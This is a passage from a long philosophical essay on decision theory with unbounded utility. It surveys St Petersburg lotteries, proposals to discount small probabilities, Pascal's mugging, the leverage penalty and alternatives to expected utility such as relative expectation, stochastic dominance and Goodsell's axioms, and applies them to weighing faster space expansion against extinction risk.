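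A simple answer to that puzzle is that no ordinary probability distribution makes every whole number equally likely, because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. That answer doesn't work for a St Petersburg lottery, because its probabilities do add up to 1.

A utilitarian could also accept such lotteries but deny that they affect her choices. She might say that for futures beyond some enormous size, we have no evidence that one action makes them more likely than another does, so the probabilities are equal and cancel. This may be true of many everyday choices, but it is hard to believe of choices that affect the risk of extinction. A policy that makes humanity more likely to survive also makes every future that depends on our survival more likely, however large, unless something else offsets the effect.

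For someone whose beliefs about the future already include lotteries like these, the theorems seem to count mainly against anteriority and separability as fully general principles. They don't show that adding up welfare is the wrong way to compare outcomes we are sure of. But if all lives are equally happy, comparing certain outcomes tells us only that more lives are better than fewer. The claim that twice as many lives are twice as good, in the sense that matters for gambles, came from the example with two planets. That example is still a good reason to accept a half chance of 2 trillion lives in place of 1 trillion for sure, but it no longer shows how to choose between faster expansion and better odds of survival when there is no limit to how many people there could be.

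## Can very large, unlikely outcomes be ignored or given smaller probabilities?

A total utilitarian can keep the view that twice as many lives are twice as good and change the probabilities instead, since expected utility is finite if the largest futures are unlikely enough. She could treat very small probabilities as zero when she makes a decision, even if she believes they are above zero. Or she could argue that sensible beliefs never give enormous futures enough probability to make expected utility infinite.

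### Counting small probabilities as zero

Nicolas Bernoulli, who had suggested ignoring small probabilities in 1714, tried the idea out in 1728 on Cramer's version of the game, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. Cramer had explained a sensible person's refusal to pay 20 coins by the small extra pleasure that huge sums bring. Bernoulli thought such a person simply feels certain of winning less than 20 coins. The chance of winning 32 coins or more is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so this person must be treating a probability of 1/32 as zero. The prize of 16 coins also has a probability of 1/32, which leaves only the four smaller prizes. Each contributes half a coin, so the game is worth 2 coins. (In 1732 Nicolas kept the prize of 16 coins, got 2.5, and admitted that the reasoning was not very exact.)

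He also saw that nobody could say exactly where the cut-off should be. He wrote that there is no more reason to count a probability of 1/100 as zero than a probability of 1/99. Cramer replied that his own solution was easier to use, because he could ask himself how much money would satisfy him but could never find the point at which a probability becomes zero.

The French naturalist Buffon ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000. Hey and colleagues explain that he took this figure from mortality tables, where it is roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on any given day, a risk the man doesn't worry about. With this threshold, the game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on is worth $13, because each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value and only the first 13 are likely enough to count. Heads first comes on toss 13 with probability 1/8,192 and on toss 14 with probability 1/16,384. The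 mathematician Condorcet preferred a threshold of 1 in 144,768, which makes the game worth $17.

The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed that people ignore the chance of dying today but thought they do so because they don't think about it. He asked whether we would be as calm if our name were on one of 10,000 tickets in a public lottery to choose someone to die at once. Ignored risks can also add up. A man who ignores a daily risk of death of just under 1 in 10,000 would refuse each morning to pay a cent to remove that day's risk, yet over 20 years he has about a 52% chance of dying.

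In 2019 Monton revived the proposal to set small probabilities to zero and then maximise expected utility as usual, which he called "Nicolausian discounting". He left the threshold up to each person, within reason. At most 10,000 outcomes can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, so under Buffon's threshold every expected utility is a finite sum. This is an advantage over ordinary expected utility, but it depends on how we count outcomes.

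### One outcome or a thousand?

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of creating a trillion happy lives. We can divide this good outcome into 1,000 outcomes by specifying which of 1,000 equally likely tickets wins a raffle on the same day. Each then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so under Buffon's threshold we ignore them all. The policy's value falls from 10 billion expected lives to zero, although only the description has changed.

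We could treat equally good outcomes as one outcome. That fixes this example, but not a game that the philosopher Alexander Pruss describes in *How to discount small probabilities* (2022). The player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 999,998, each of the million possible results has a probability of one in a million. The player can lose at most $1 and wins almost $500,000 on average, yet the probability of every result is below the threshold. Possible futures are like this, since two of them will rarely contain exactly the same number of people.

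Perhaps we should ignore outcomes only until their combined probability reaches 1 in 10,000. In Pruss's game that would be 100 results, but all the results in the game are equally likely, so we need another way to choose which 100. Under tail discounting, we ignore a good result if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and a bad result if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. This removes about 100 of the best results and about 100 of the worst, and hardly changes the average.

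Tail discounting can make a tiny change in probability enormously important. Suppose the largest future we are considering has 10^50 lives, and we ignore it because its chance is just under our threshold of 1 in 10,000. If some action raises that chance by one in a billion, just enough to cross the threshold, the future contributes 10^46 expected lives. Tail discounting then implies that we should sacrifice everyone alive today for that increase, which is the kind of reckless choice that ignoring small probabilities was meant to prevent.

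In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to reckless verdicts or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

### Mixing can reverse a preference

A woman can choose between saving 10 lives for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving 1,000. She prefers the gamble. Now suppose her choice takes effect only if her number is drawn from 6,000 numbers, and otherwise nothing happens.

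| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the draw | 10 lives for certain | 1/2 chance of 1,000 lives |
| Value to her | 10 | 500 |
| With the draw | 1/6,000 chance of 10 lives | 1/12,000 chance of 1,000 lives |
| Value to her, with Buffon's threshold | 0.0017 | 0 |

The draw reduces both chances in the same proportion, but only B's falls below the threshold, so she now prefers A. This violates independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing lotteries.

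Someone can exploit her reversal. Suppose she starts with B, subject to the draw, and pays a cent to exchange it for A. If her number doesn't come up, she has lost a cent. If it does, she has A for certain, and she pays another cent to exchange it for B. Either way, she ends up with what her original ticket would have given her and has paid at least a cent. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers several ways to avoid such exploitation and concludes that the problem still undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

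Kosonen also shows that the proposal violates continuity. For example, one option might save 10 lives for certain, while a gamble has some chance of saving a trillion. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 the gamble is worth 100 million lives, but at any lower probability it is worth nothing, so no probability makes it exactly as good as saving the 10 lives.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that a person who ignores a small risk will be indifferent between that risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and running the same risk of a much worse one. She also won't accept any bet on that event, however generous the terms. For example, if she ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance that a dam will burst, she won't pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 million if it does.

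Christiano thought reversals like these were bizarre, and found ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than giving up unbounded utility. The objections about mixing matter most to someone who otherwise accepts expected utility. Monton can reply that he is not committed to independence, but he then needs another reason to maximise expected utility after removing the small probabilities.

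### Are the troublesome probabilities small?

A defender could limit the proposal to guesses about how the world works. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, like those in a fair lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect our uncertainty about what the world is like. We know a good deal about a lottery with a million tickets, but someone who gives a strange theory of physics a one-in-a-million probability may mean little more than "very unlikely". The case for ignoring such numbers is stronger, since the true figure could be a thousand times smaller.

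Christiano's cosmological cases are uncertainties of this kind, but he gave them probabilities between 1% and 20%. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats one in 10 billion as small enough to ignore and one in 100 as definitely too large. It suggests a conservative threshold of one in a million, because people routinely reduce or insure against risks of about that size. Excluding all of Christiano's cases would require a threshold above 20%. Someone who used that threshold would ignore the one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette and play for a small fee.

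Ignoring probabilities below some threshold makes the expected values finite, but the answer then depends on which threshold we choose. In the earlier comparison, the largest future with exponential returns had a probability of 1 in 1,000. With a threshold of 1 in 2,000, we still count that future and faster expansion is better, but with a threshold of 1 in 500, we ignore it and improving the odds of survival is better. Neither threshold is obviously more reasonable than the other.

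### Beliefs that keep the sums finite

Instead of ignoring some of her beliefs, a person could have beliefs that never cause the problem. The strictest way is to allow only lotteries with finite support, which give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. Her expected utility is then finite, because it lies between the utilities of the worst and best outcomes.

The drawback is that she must be completely certain that the population won't exceed some number. If she gives every population above 10^50 a probability of zero, no later evidence can change her mind, because updating on evidence multiplies a probability by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. Even if she discovered a computer that runs forever without using energy, she would still have to believe that the future can't contain 10^51 lives.

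Christiano had another objection. Suppose a woman may face infinitely many decisions during her life, each with finitely many possible outcomes. How her parents raise her affects all these decisions, so her parents face a lottery with infinitely many outcomes, even though she never does.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a looser condition in reply to Christiano. He didn't like unbounded utility, but he thought it was acceptable if extremely good and extremely bad events were unlikely enough. More precisely, utility should be integrable under a person's probabilities, which means her expected gains and expected losses are both finite. She can give every population a positive probability, as long as the probabilities fall quickly enough as populations get larger.

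To see how quickly that is, suppose she is sure there will be at least a trillion happy lives, and the chance of at least N trillion falls as N grows. The expected number of lives, in trillions, is the sum of these chances for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

| Chance of at least N trillion lives | Chance of at least a million trillion lives | Expected number of lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N² | 1 in a trillion | 1.6 trillion |
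| 1/N^1.1 | 1 in 4 million | 10.6 trillion |
| 1/N^1.01 | 1 in 1.15 million | 100.6 trillion |
| 1/N | 1 in a million | Infinite |

The last row takes Ord's odds for how long humanity will last and applies them to population. The last two rows give chances of a million trillion lives that differ by only about 15%, but one expected value is finite and the other is infinite. Nobody has evidence about the distant future that could distinguish between them, so even a person who meets Garrabrant's condition may have little idea what her expected value is.

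His condition still holds after ordinary learning. If the expected population is 100 trillion and someone learns something that had a 1 in 10 chance of being true, the new expectation is at most 1,000 trillion. The condition also holds for any mixture of finitely many acceptable lotteries. An infinite mixture can violate it, because a St Petersburg lottery is an infinite mixture of sure prizes, each of which is acceptable.

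One odd consequence of Garrabrant's condition is that a person's values limit what she may believe. Suppose the chance of 2^n trillion lives is 1/2^n. A person whose utility is the base-2 logarithm of the population in trillions then has an expected utility of 2. A total utilitarian with the same beliefs has an infinite expected utility, so the condition requires her to change them, although both people have the same evidence. Only bounded utility functions give a finite expected utility under every probability distribution. If utility always lies between −100 and 100, so does expected utility, whatever the probabilities are. If utility is unbounded, we can always build a St Petersburg lottery for it, and the condition requires giving that lottery a probability of zero.

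### Why open-minded beliefs cause trouble

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that if a reasoner with unbounded utility takes every computable hypothesis seriously, the probabilities of very large outcomes do not fall fast enough for expected utility to converge. Theoretical models of AI such as AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every possible program, use probabilities of this kind.

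In de Blanc's model, the world is like a machine that takes in a whole number and returns another. The reasoner has tried finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one. A hypothesis is a rule that gives an output for every input, and she considers every rule that a computer program could follow and that fits the results so far. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The probability of each hypothesis is above zero, and there is a program that calculates a positive number no greater than that probability.
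- Utility is unbounded, and its size (ignoring whether it is positive or negative) is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a program can calculate.

The expected utility of every untried input then fails to converge. For utility functions that a program can calculate, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

Short descriptions can specify enormous numbers. Suppose each extra character in a hypothesis divides its probability by 100. If the hypothesis describes a population of 9^9, that is about 387 million people. Adding "^9" makes the hypothesis 10,000 times less likely but raises the population to 9^(9^9), a number with more than 369 million digits. Each further "^9" divides the probability by another 10,000 but multiplies the population by far more.

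The proof shows that any heavier penalty on powers would also fail, as long as it is computable. We list all programs in order and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. No program can take any j and return a number larger than B(j). If one could, we could write a second program that finds its own place j on the list and returns the first program's number for j. That number could not be larger than B(j), because the second program is one of the first j.

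Next, we turn each record-setting program into a hypothesis. The hypothesis gives the known outputs for the inputs the reasoner has tried. For the new input, it searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the record. A program can calculate a lower limit for the hypothesis's probability, so it can also calculate a utility large enough that multiplying it by the probability gives at least 1. The records exceed this utility infinitely often, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum can't converge.

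If hypotheses can include chance, there is a shorter argument. A simple program can toss a coin until it lands heads, then search through possible outcomes until it finds one with a utility of at least 2^n, where n is the number of tosses. This program is a St Petersburg lottery, and the reasoner gives it some positive probability, so her expected utility can't be finite.

Nobody consciously assigns probabilities to every program, so the theorem doesn't show that an actual person's expected utilities diverge. But a total utilitarian who wants hers to converge must go beyond a general preference for simple theories and either rule out some computable hypotheses completely or make their probabilities fall faster than any computable function.

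### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a case in which someone exploits this gap between size and probability. In Bostrom's version, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger says that a promise to repay 2,000 times the value would be worth accepting even if it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept. Pascal replies that such a large repayment is less likely still. But if he gives every promise some chance of being kept, and that chance doesn't fall in proportion to the amount promised, a large enough promise will make the offer worth accepting. The mugger eventually offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, the offer is worth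 1,000 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Each extra arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion. Christiano's 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a power tower of about 7.6 trillion threes.

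One option is to treat bigger promises as less believable. If the chance that the mugger can provide N happy days is 1/N², the offer is worth 1/N of a day, so raising the promise makes it worse. This describes well how we treat strangers who promise money, but de Blanc's theorem shows why it is hard to turn into a general rule, since a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few characters to write.

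### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall as the number of people affected grows. He doubted that a random person's claims about what they can affect have much to do with how many people could be hurt. Only about one person in N can control the fate of N others. So before looking at any evidence, we should think it about N times less likely that our own choice controls N lives.

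This is called the leverage penalty, and it cancels the effect of the number of people at stake. If a threat to N people would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine, the penalty divides that chance by N. The expected number of deaths is then one millionth, however large N is, and preventing that isn't worth five dollars.

The penalty would also stabilise the comparison between faster expansion and better odds of survival. If we divide the expected gains in each possible future by the number of lives in it, faster expansion scores about 0.01 and survival about 0.001. Adding even larger futures makes little difference, because the size of a future no longer affects its weight. On these made-up figures, faster expansion is better and would stay better unless we greatly reduced the 1% probability of exponential returns.

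But the penalty requires remarkable confidence that very large outcomes won't happen. It would reduce the 1% chance of the future with 10^250 lives to one in 10^252. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that a person who used the penalty would have to reject any theory on which we can affect vast numbers of people, even when the evidence for it seemed overwhelming. Suppose an experiment suggests that our choices affect 10^100 people, and its results are 10^30 times as likely if this is true as if it is false. A person who started with odds of one in 10^100 should still put them at about one in 10^70. She would have to conclude that something was wrong with her instruments, and find a new way to dismiss each repetition of the experiment until the combined evidence was strong enough to outweigh her starting odds.

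It may be reasonable to doubt that one person's decision is pivotal for 3↑↑↑3 others, but Christiano thought the penalty didn't address how much more a huge universe matters than a small one, which a total utilitarian also needs to know. His point about correlated lunches showed that even ordinary choices can have huge stakes in a huge universe where nobody has special leverage.

If the penalty were applied to whole universes, it would also make a universe with 3↑↑↑3 people about 3↑↑↑3 times less likely than ours. Christiano's figure is only 2^1000 times less likely, which allows a thousand extra bits to describe whatever makes the universe so large, if each bit halves its probability. Some people even argue that we should be confident the world is giant, because a world with more observers is more likely to contain us. Any of the thresholds above would exclude a probability of 2^−1000, so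 Monton could ignore this universe, but someone who wants to respect all her probabilities would have to take it into account.

### Soares's hope for a better theory

Soares also disliked the idea of dividing every probability by N. He hoped that a correct account of reasoning would solve the problem without a special penalty. For example, anyone who plays a long St Petersburg game has to exist inside the world that contains it. Perhaps that makes such games less likely than their short descriptions suggest, in some way we don't yet understand.

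He also guessed that the whole of reality might have a best possible arrangement, which would give utility a maximum. Or mathematicians might come to reject very large numbers, so that "3↑↑↑3" wouldn't refer to a number until someone had done a comparable amount of work to calculate it. He compared being asked to imagine a St Petersburg lottery with being asked to imagine an exact physical copy of yourself that isn't conscious. He thought the right answer to both might be to refuse and explain what is wrong with the request.

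He didn't claim to have that explanation. Another participant in the discussion was developing a theory of how agents should reason about a world that includes them. She thought her theory had almost no bearing on this problem and that utility should still be bounded. Soares replied that he was still confused, and that many proposed solutions seemed to come from people who had committed themselves too early. That is a fair reason to keep looking, but it doesn't change the expected values.

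Christiano pointed out that someone who has to compare extinction risk with faster expansion needs a temporary rule. He thought this rule shouldn't let the possibility of a huge universe determine everything, and he suspected that whatever theory Soares eventually accepted wouldn't either.

### Does a finite universe settle it?

One reader of Christiano's proofs argued that physics might rule out the infinitely many outcomes they require. The part of the universe that we can affect before the useful energy runs out has a finite volume, and each unit of volume may be able to hold only a limited amount of information. If so, the future we can affect can unfold in only finitely many distinguishable ways. The number of happy lives then has a maximum, so no lottery over these futures is a St Petersburg lottery.

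This is the most concrete version of the proposal to limit beliefs, because it is based on evidence instead of a rule adopted for convenience. But like the finite-bank reply, it works only for someone who is certain. Here, they must be certain about the limit on information, when the energy runs out and how far we can reach. Physicists have revised their views on the size of the universe several times, so even 99.9% confidence in these limits would be high.

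Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. He compares these probabilities to the Pasadena game and to the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which the chance of a result above N, or below −N, falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. The expected gains are then infinite, as in the last row of the table of populations, and so are the expected losses. If he is right, a person who limits her beliefs to keep her expected values finite must believe something the evidence doesn't support. If she follows the evidence and compares options only by expected value, no option she ever faces is better than any other.

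## Can options be ranked without finite expected utilities?

Some options are easy to compare even though they have no expected utility. Anyone would prefer a 99% chance of a St Petersburg lottery whose prizes are happy lives, and a 1% chance of the same lottery with miserable lives, to the same gamble with the probabilities swapped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility, each of which has led philosophers to propose alternatives. The alternatives for unbounded value mostly agree with expected utility in ordinary choices and are meant to rank some of the options that it can't.

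### Averaging the differences

The rule mentioned earlier, Colyvan's relative expectation theory, averages the differences in utility between two options over the possible states of the world. If the average is positive, the first option is better, and neither option needs a value of its own. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) gives an example in which one option yields 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while another yields 6 on heads and 2 on tails. The differences are 4 and −2, so the first option is better by 1 unit on average. Expected utility theory gives the same answer, since the options' expected utilities are 5 and 4.

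Comparing the games by the average difference between their prizes puts Petrograd, the St Petersburg game with a bonus of 1 unit on every prize, ahead by 1. This method also ranks Petrograd higher in the harder case where Petrograd pays one unit less than St Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 100, because the average difference is still almost exactly 1.

Relative expectation can also help Hájek and Smithson's diner, who couldn't choose between pizza and Chinese food. In Goodsell's version, a meteorite might kill everyone before dinner arrives and send them to heaven for a number of days that depends on a St Petersburg game. Both meals then have infinite expected utility. But if the choice of meal doesn't affect the meteorite or what happens afterwards, the difference in utility between the meals is zero in the states where the meteorite hits, and she can order whichever food she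 prefers.

Relative expectation fails when the two options depend on separate coins. In Russell and Isaacs's example, a stranger offers Lin $100 plus a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for her own ticket. Her average gain from swapping is minus infinity given any result of the stranger's game, but plus infinity given any result of hers. The expected gains and losses from swapping are therefore both infinite, so relative expectation doesn't rank the two options, even though the stranger is offering the same odds and an extra $100.

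Choices about the future raise the same difficulty. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival, after which the number of happy lives follows a St Petersburg lottery, and a safety policy would raise that chance to 90.1%. If the policy changes only whether humanity survives, the outcomes differ only in the 0.1% of states where it prevents extinction, and the policy is infinitely better than doing nothing. But the policy would also change who meets whom and which discoveries come first, so the population with it might be almost unrelated to the population without it. If the two population sizes are independent, the average difference between them is undefined. Each option's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the change in the result comes entirely from how we match the options' outcomes state by state.

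Goodsell points out that real uncertainty comes from things like the weather, people's moods and the paths of asteroids, not from one sequence of coin tosses that decides everything. He shows how to compare options without a list of states, by asking what would happen if we chose each one. That makes the method more realistic, but we still need to know how the possible results of the two choices are correlated.

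*How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* revises Colyvan and Hájek's version of relative expectation to try to make it a workable extension of expected utility.

### Same odds, different value

Relative expectation assumes that the value of a swap depends on the difference between what we get and what we give up. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane rely on a similar principle they call coherent indifference, under which gaining one ticket and giving up an equally good one is worth nothing. We can use the linked tickets from earlier to show that this principle conflicts with valuing tickets only by their odds. X is a St Petersburg ticket, and a separate coin decides which of Y and Z pays 2 while the other pays twice as much as X.

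| X pays | Y and Z pay if the separate coin lands heads | Y and Z pay if the separate coin lands tails | Y + Z | 2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 and 16 | 16 and 2 | 18 | 16 |
| … | … | … | … | … |

All three tickets have the same odds, so suppose we say that they are equally good. By coherent indifference, gaining Y and giving up X is worth nothing, and so is gaining X and giving up Z. These two swaps are equally good, so the difference between them must be worth nothing too. But that difference is

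(Y − X) − (X − Z) = Y + Z − 2X = 2

however the coins land. A sure gain of 2 units would be worth nothing, which is absurd.

The contradiction requires infinitely many possible prizes. If X could pay at most 8, Y and Z could pay as much as 16, so they wouldn't have the same odds as X.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane keep their principle and accept that tickets with the same odds can differ in value. Goodsell considers a stronger version, which he calls addition invariance: one option is at least as good as another exactly when gaining the first and giving up the second is at least as good as no change. Together with some weak assumptions, it implies relative expectation whenever the difference between two options can take only finitely many values. It also implies Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options are equally good given some event, we can compare them by what they offer when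 that event doesn't occur.

A single principle that explains so much is attractive, but Goodsell rejects it because he finds it too hard to believe that a gamble's value depends on more than its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Rejecting it also makes the theory easier to apply to the far future, where we have some idea of the probabilities but hardly any idea how to match the states.

### The average of many plays

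The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed a rule in 2008 that needs only the odds. A game has a weak expectation of w if, for any margin of error, the probability that a player's average winnings per game are within that margin of w approaches 1 as she plays more times.

The weak expectation of the Pasadena game is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, even though its expected utility is undefined. This is because a single extreme result becomes less likely to dominate the average as the number of plays grows. In a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that at least one play wins or loses more than a million units. In a trillion plays, there is about a 3% chance that at least one wins or loses more than a trillion, and this chance keeps falling towards zero with more plays. Without such results, the average is very likely to be close to 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sums to the natural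 logarithm of 2, and the approximation improves as the number of plays grows.

This partly answers Nover and Hájek's objection about the dropped cards, because the average of a million plays doesn't depend on the order in which the possible payoffs are listed. The terms appear in their usual order because the rarer payoffs are also larger, so they start to matter only after more plays. Easwaran's rule also ranks Altadena above Pasadena, since adding 1 to every payoff raises the weak expectation to 1.69.

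The expectation is "weak" because the average payoff never settles permanently. If someone played Pasadena forever, huge gains or losses would keep pulling her average away from 0.69, though less and less often.

In the St Petersburg game, the chance that at least one prize exceeds the number of plays doesn't shrink toward zero as the number of plays grows. It is about 85% for a million plays and about 84% for a trillion. The average prize tends to rise by about 1 unit each time the number of plays doubles, so it doesn't approach any finite number. Easwaran's rule therefore can't show that a bonus improves the game. It also gives the Alternating St Petersburg Game no value, because the gains and losses in that game are as large and as likely as the prizes in the original.

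One can also ask why the average should matter to someone who plays only once. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) applies the same worry to expected utility itself. The mathematical guarantee concerns an infinitely long run of independent gambles, which no actual person faces.

### Stochastic dominance as the whole rule

Tarsney proposes using stochastic dominance as the complete rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under this rule, a person may choose an option exactly when no other available option stochastically dominates it.

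Few decision theorists deny that we should avoid dominated options. For any level of value, the alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching it as the dominated option does. This principle is enough to reject the 99% chance of a lottery over miserable lives. It is also enough to prefer the stranger's ticket with the extra $100 to Lin's, and a 90.1% chance of survival to a 90% chance, without deciding how to match the states.

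But stochastic dominance leaves many other pairs unranked. A half chance of saving 1,000 lives doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option gives a slightly better chance of saving at least 10. Stochastic dominance also doesn't rank the St Petersburg game against Petrograd with the smaller prize for toss 100, because the St Petersburg game gives a higher chance of winning at least 2^100 units. Taken alone, Tarsney's rule would therefore permit choices that almost everyone considers unreasonable.

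He replies that a person who cares about the total value of the world never chooses between these gambles alone, because she is also uncertain about everything her choice doesn't affect. This background uncertainty can make one option dominate another, even if neither would dominate without it.

Suppose a rescuer can either save one life for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. She cares about the total number of happy lives, and she is unsure how many there are apart from those she might save. Below the middle of her distribution for this background total, the chance that the total falls below a threshold shrinks by 10% each time the threshold is lowered by one life. Above the middle, the chance that the total exceeds a threshold likewise shrinks by 10% each time the threshold is raised by one life.

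Saving one life then reduces her chance of falling below any low threshold by 10%. Saving three would reduce it by 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, so a half chance of saving three reduces it by about 13.6%. The gamble therefore reduces her chance of a low total by more than the sure option does, and it also gives her a better chance of a high one. It stochastically dominates saving one life, so she must take it.

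If the chance instead halved with each life, saving one life would reduce her chance of a low total by 50%, while the gamble would reduce it by only 43.75%, and neither option would dominate. The gamble dominates when the reduction per life is at most about 38%. The wider the range of her background uncertainty, the more closely stochastic dominance agrees with expected value.

Tarsney's condition requires that the probabilities of very high and very low totals in the background distribution (its tails) shrink no faster than exponentially. The background may even have no expected value, as with the Cauchy distribution that Wilkinson compares to the future.

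The rule also permits people to refuse long shots. Suppose the rescuer can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving as many lives as we like. However large the prize, the gamble can reduce her chance of a low total by at most one in a billion, since that is its chance of saving anyone. It can dominate only if saving one life for certain reduces her chance of a low total by even less, which requires background uncertainty spread over roughly a billion lives or more. For any given background uncertainty, she may ignore sufficiently small probabilities, whatever the prize.

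This gives Tarsney a principled way to separate ordinary gambles from Pascal's mugging. But a total utilitarian may be uncertain about a vast number of lives, and the rule then requires many more long-shot gambles. If the background has exponential tails on a scale of 10^20 lives, a one in 10^15 chance of saving 10^16 lives dominates saving one life for certain. Someone who adopted the rule to avoid recklessness would still have to take that gamble.

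### Goodsell's decision theory

Unbounded utility is also compatible with a much stronger set of principles. In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), Goodsell combines stochastic dominance with the sure-thing principle, transitivity and the requirement that any two options can be compared. His theory covers every lottery over outcomes with finite utilities, including lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

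He avoids the contradictions in Christiano's proofs by giving up the infinite forms of dominance over mixtures. The drawback is that before we learn what ticket X pays, we must treat tickets X and Y as equally good, even though Y will look better whatever we learn. Once we know what X pays, Y's even chance of 2 or 2X is worth X + 1 units.

Goodsell proves that his axioms are consistent by putting a cap on gains and losses. With a cap of 1,024 units, we count any larger gain as 1,024 and any larger loss as −1,024. Every lottery then has a finite expected utility. The St Petersburg game is worth 11 units, and the same game with a bonus of 1 is worth about 11.998. If we raise the cap, both values grow, but the game with the bonus is always worth more. A first version of the ranking ranks one lottery at least as high as another if its capped value is at least as high for every cap above some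 point.

The order of some pairs of options keeps reversing as the cap rises. To rank those pairs, Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that specifies which infinite sets of caps decide a comparison. The proof shows that a complete ranking exists but doesn't give a procedure for finding one.

More than one ranking satisfies the axioms, and these rankings disagree about some simple games. In the symmetrical St Petersburg game, the player has a 1/4 chance each of winning 2 and losing 2, a 1/8 chance each of winning 4 and losing 4, and so on. Goodsell shows that suitable choices of different caps for gains and losses can make the game equal to any finite outcome, better than all of them or worse than all of them, even though zero looks like the right value.

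The value of the Pasadena game also depends on the caps. If we cap gains and losses at the same size and then raise the cap, the value approaches 0.69. If we instead cap losses at the square of the cap on gains (for example, 1 million for losses and 1,000 for gains), we count about twice as many possible losses as gains. As the caps rise, the value then approaches 0.35, the total we got earlier by taking two losses after each gain.

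Further principles could rule out some of these answers. Goodsell suggests that changing every gain into an equal loss, and every loss into an equal gain, should reverse the ranking of any two lotteries. This change leaves the odds of the symmetrical game unchanged, so the game can't be better or worse than zero. The principle doesn't follow from his axioms, but it is consistent with them.

Even when a lottery has a finite expected utility, it doesn't follow that the lottery is worth that amount. A game that pays n units with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of 2. With any cap on the payoffs, its expected utility is below 2, so the first version of Goodsell's ranking puts the game below a sure 2 units. Another version makes them equal. Goodsell thinks we shouldn't simply assume they are equal, since the most natural argument for adding up infinitely many contributions uses the infinite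 principle he has rejected.

### Faster expansion or safer survival?

Relative expectation removes some of the difficulty in comparing action A, which speeds up the settlement of space by a year, with action B, which raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, because people whom neither action affects drop out of the comparison even if their expected number is infinite. Goodsell's axioms don't guarantee this. Unless we add another principle, they allow the ranking of two options to change when we add the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of both.

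If neither A nor B ever reduces the population, and the expected gains of each grow without limit as we include larger futures, relative expectation makes both infinitely better than doing nothing. But the difference between A's gains and B's is the running total from before, which changes sign as we add larger futures. If it keeps changing sign forever, the average difference is undefined, even if we know exactly what each action would do in every state.

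Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two actions either. B gives a higher chance that anyone survives, while A gives a higher chance of a population above 10^250, because it doubles the population in the future with exponential returns. Background uncertainty doesn't obviously let us rank them. Tarsney's results require the background to be independent of the effects of our choice, but here the number of lives we can affect depends on what kind of universe we live in. The results also cover choices with finitely many possible effects, whereas the problem with A and B comes from infinitely many possible futures.

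As with the earlier cut-offs, if we cap the number of lives, the ranking depends on where we set the cap. With a cap of 3 × 10^250 lives, A gains 10^248 expected lives from exponential returns, and B gains about 6 × 10^246 in total. If we raise the cap to 10^253, A's gain hardly changes, but B moves ahead with a gain of about 2 × 10^249, because survival in the vast universe now counts for more. A moves ahead again when the cap is high enough to include the next future with exponential returns.

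If this continues forever, one person could prefer faster expansion and another safer survival, even with the same probabilities and utilities, and neither would violate Goodsell's axioms.

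## Does a bounded utility function solve the problem, and at what cost?

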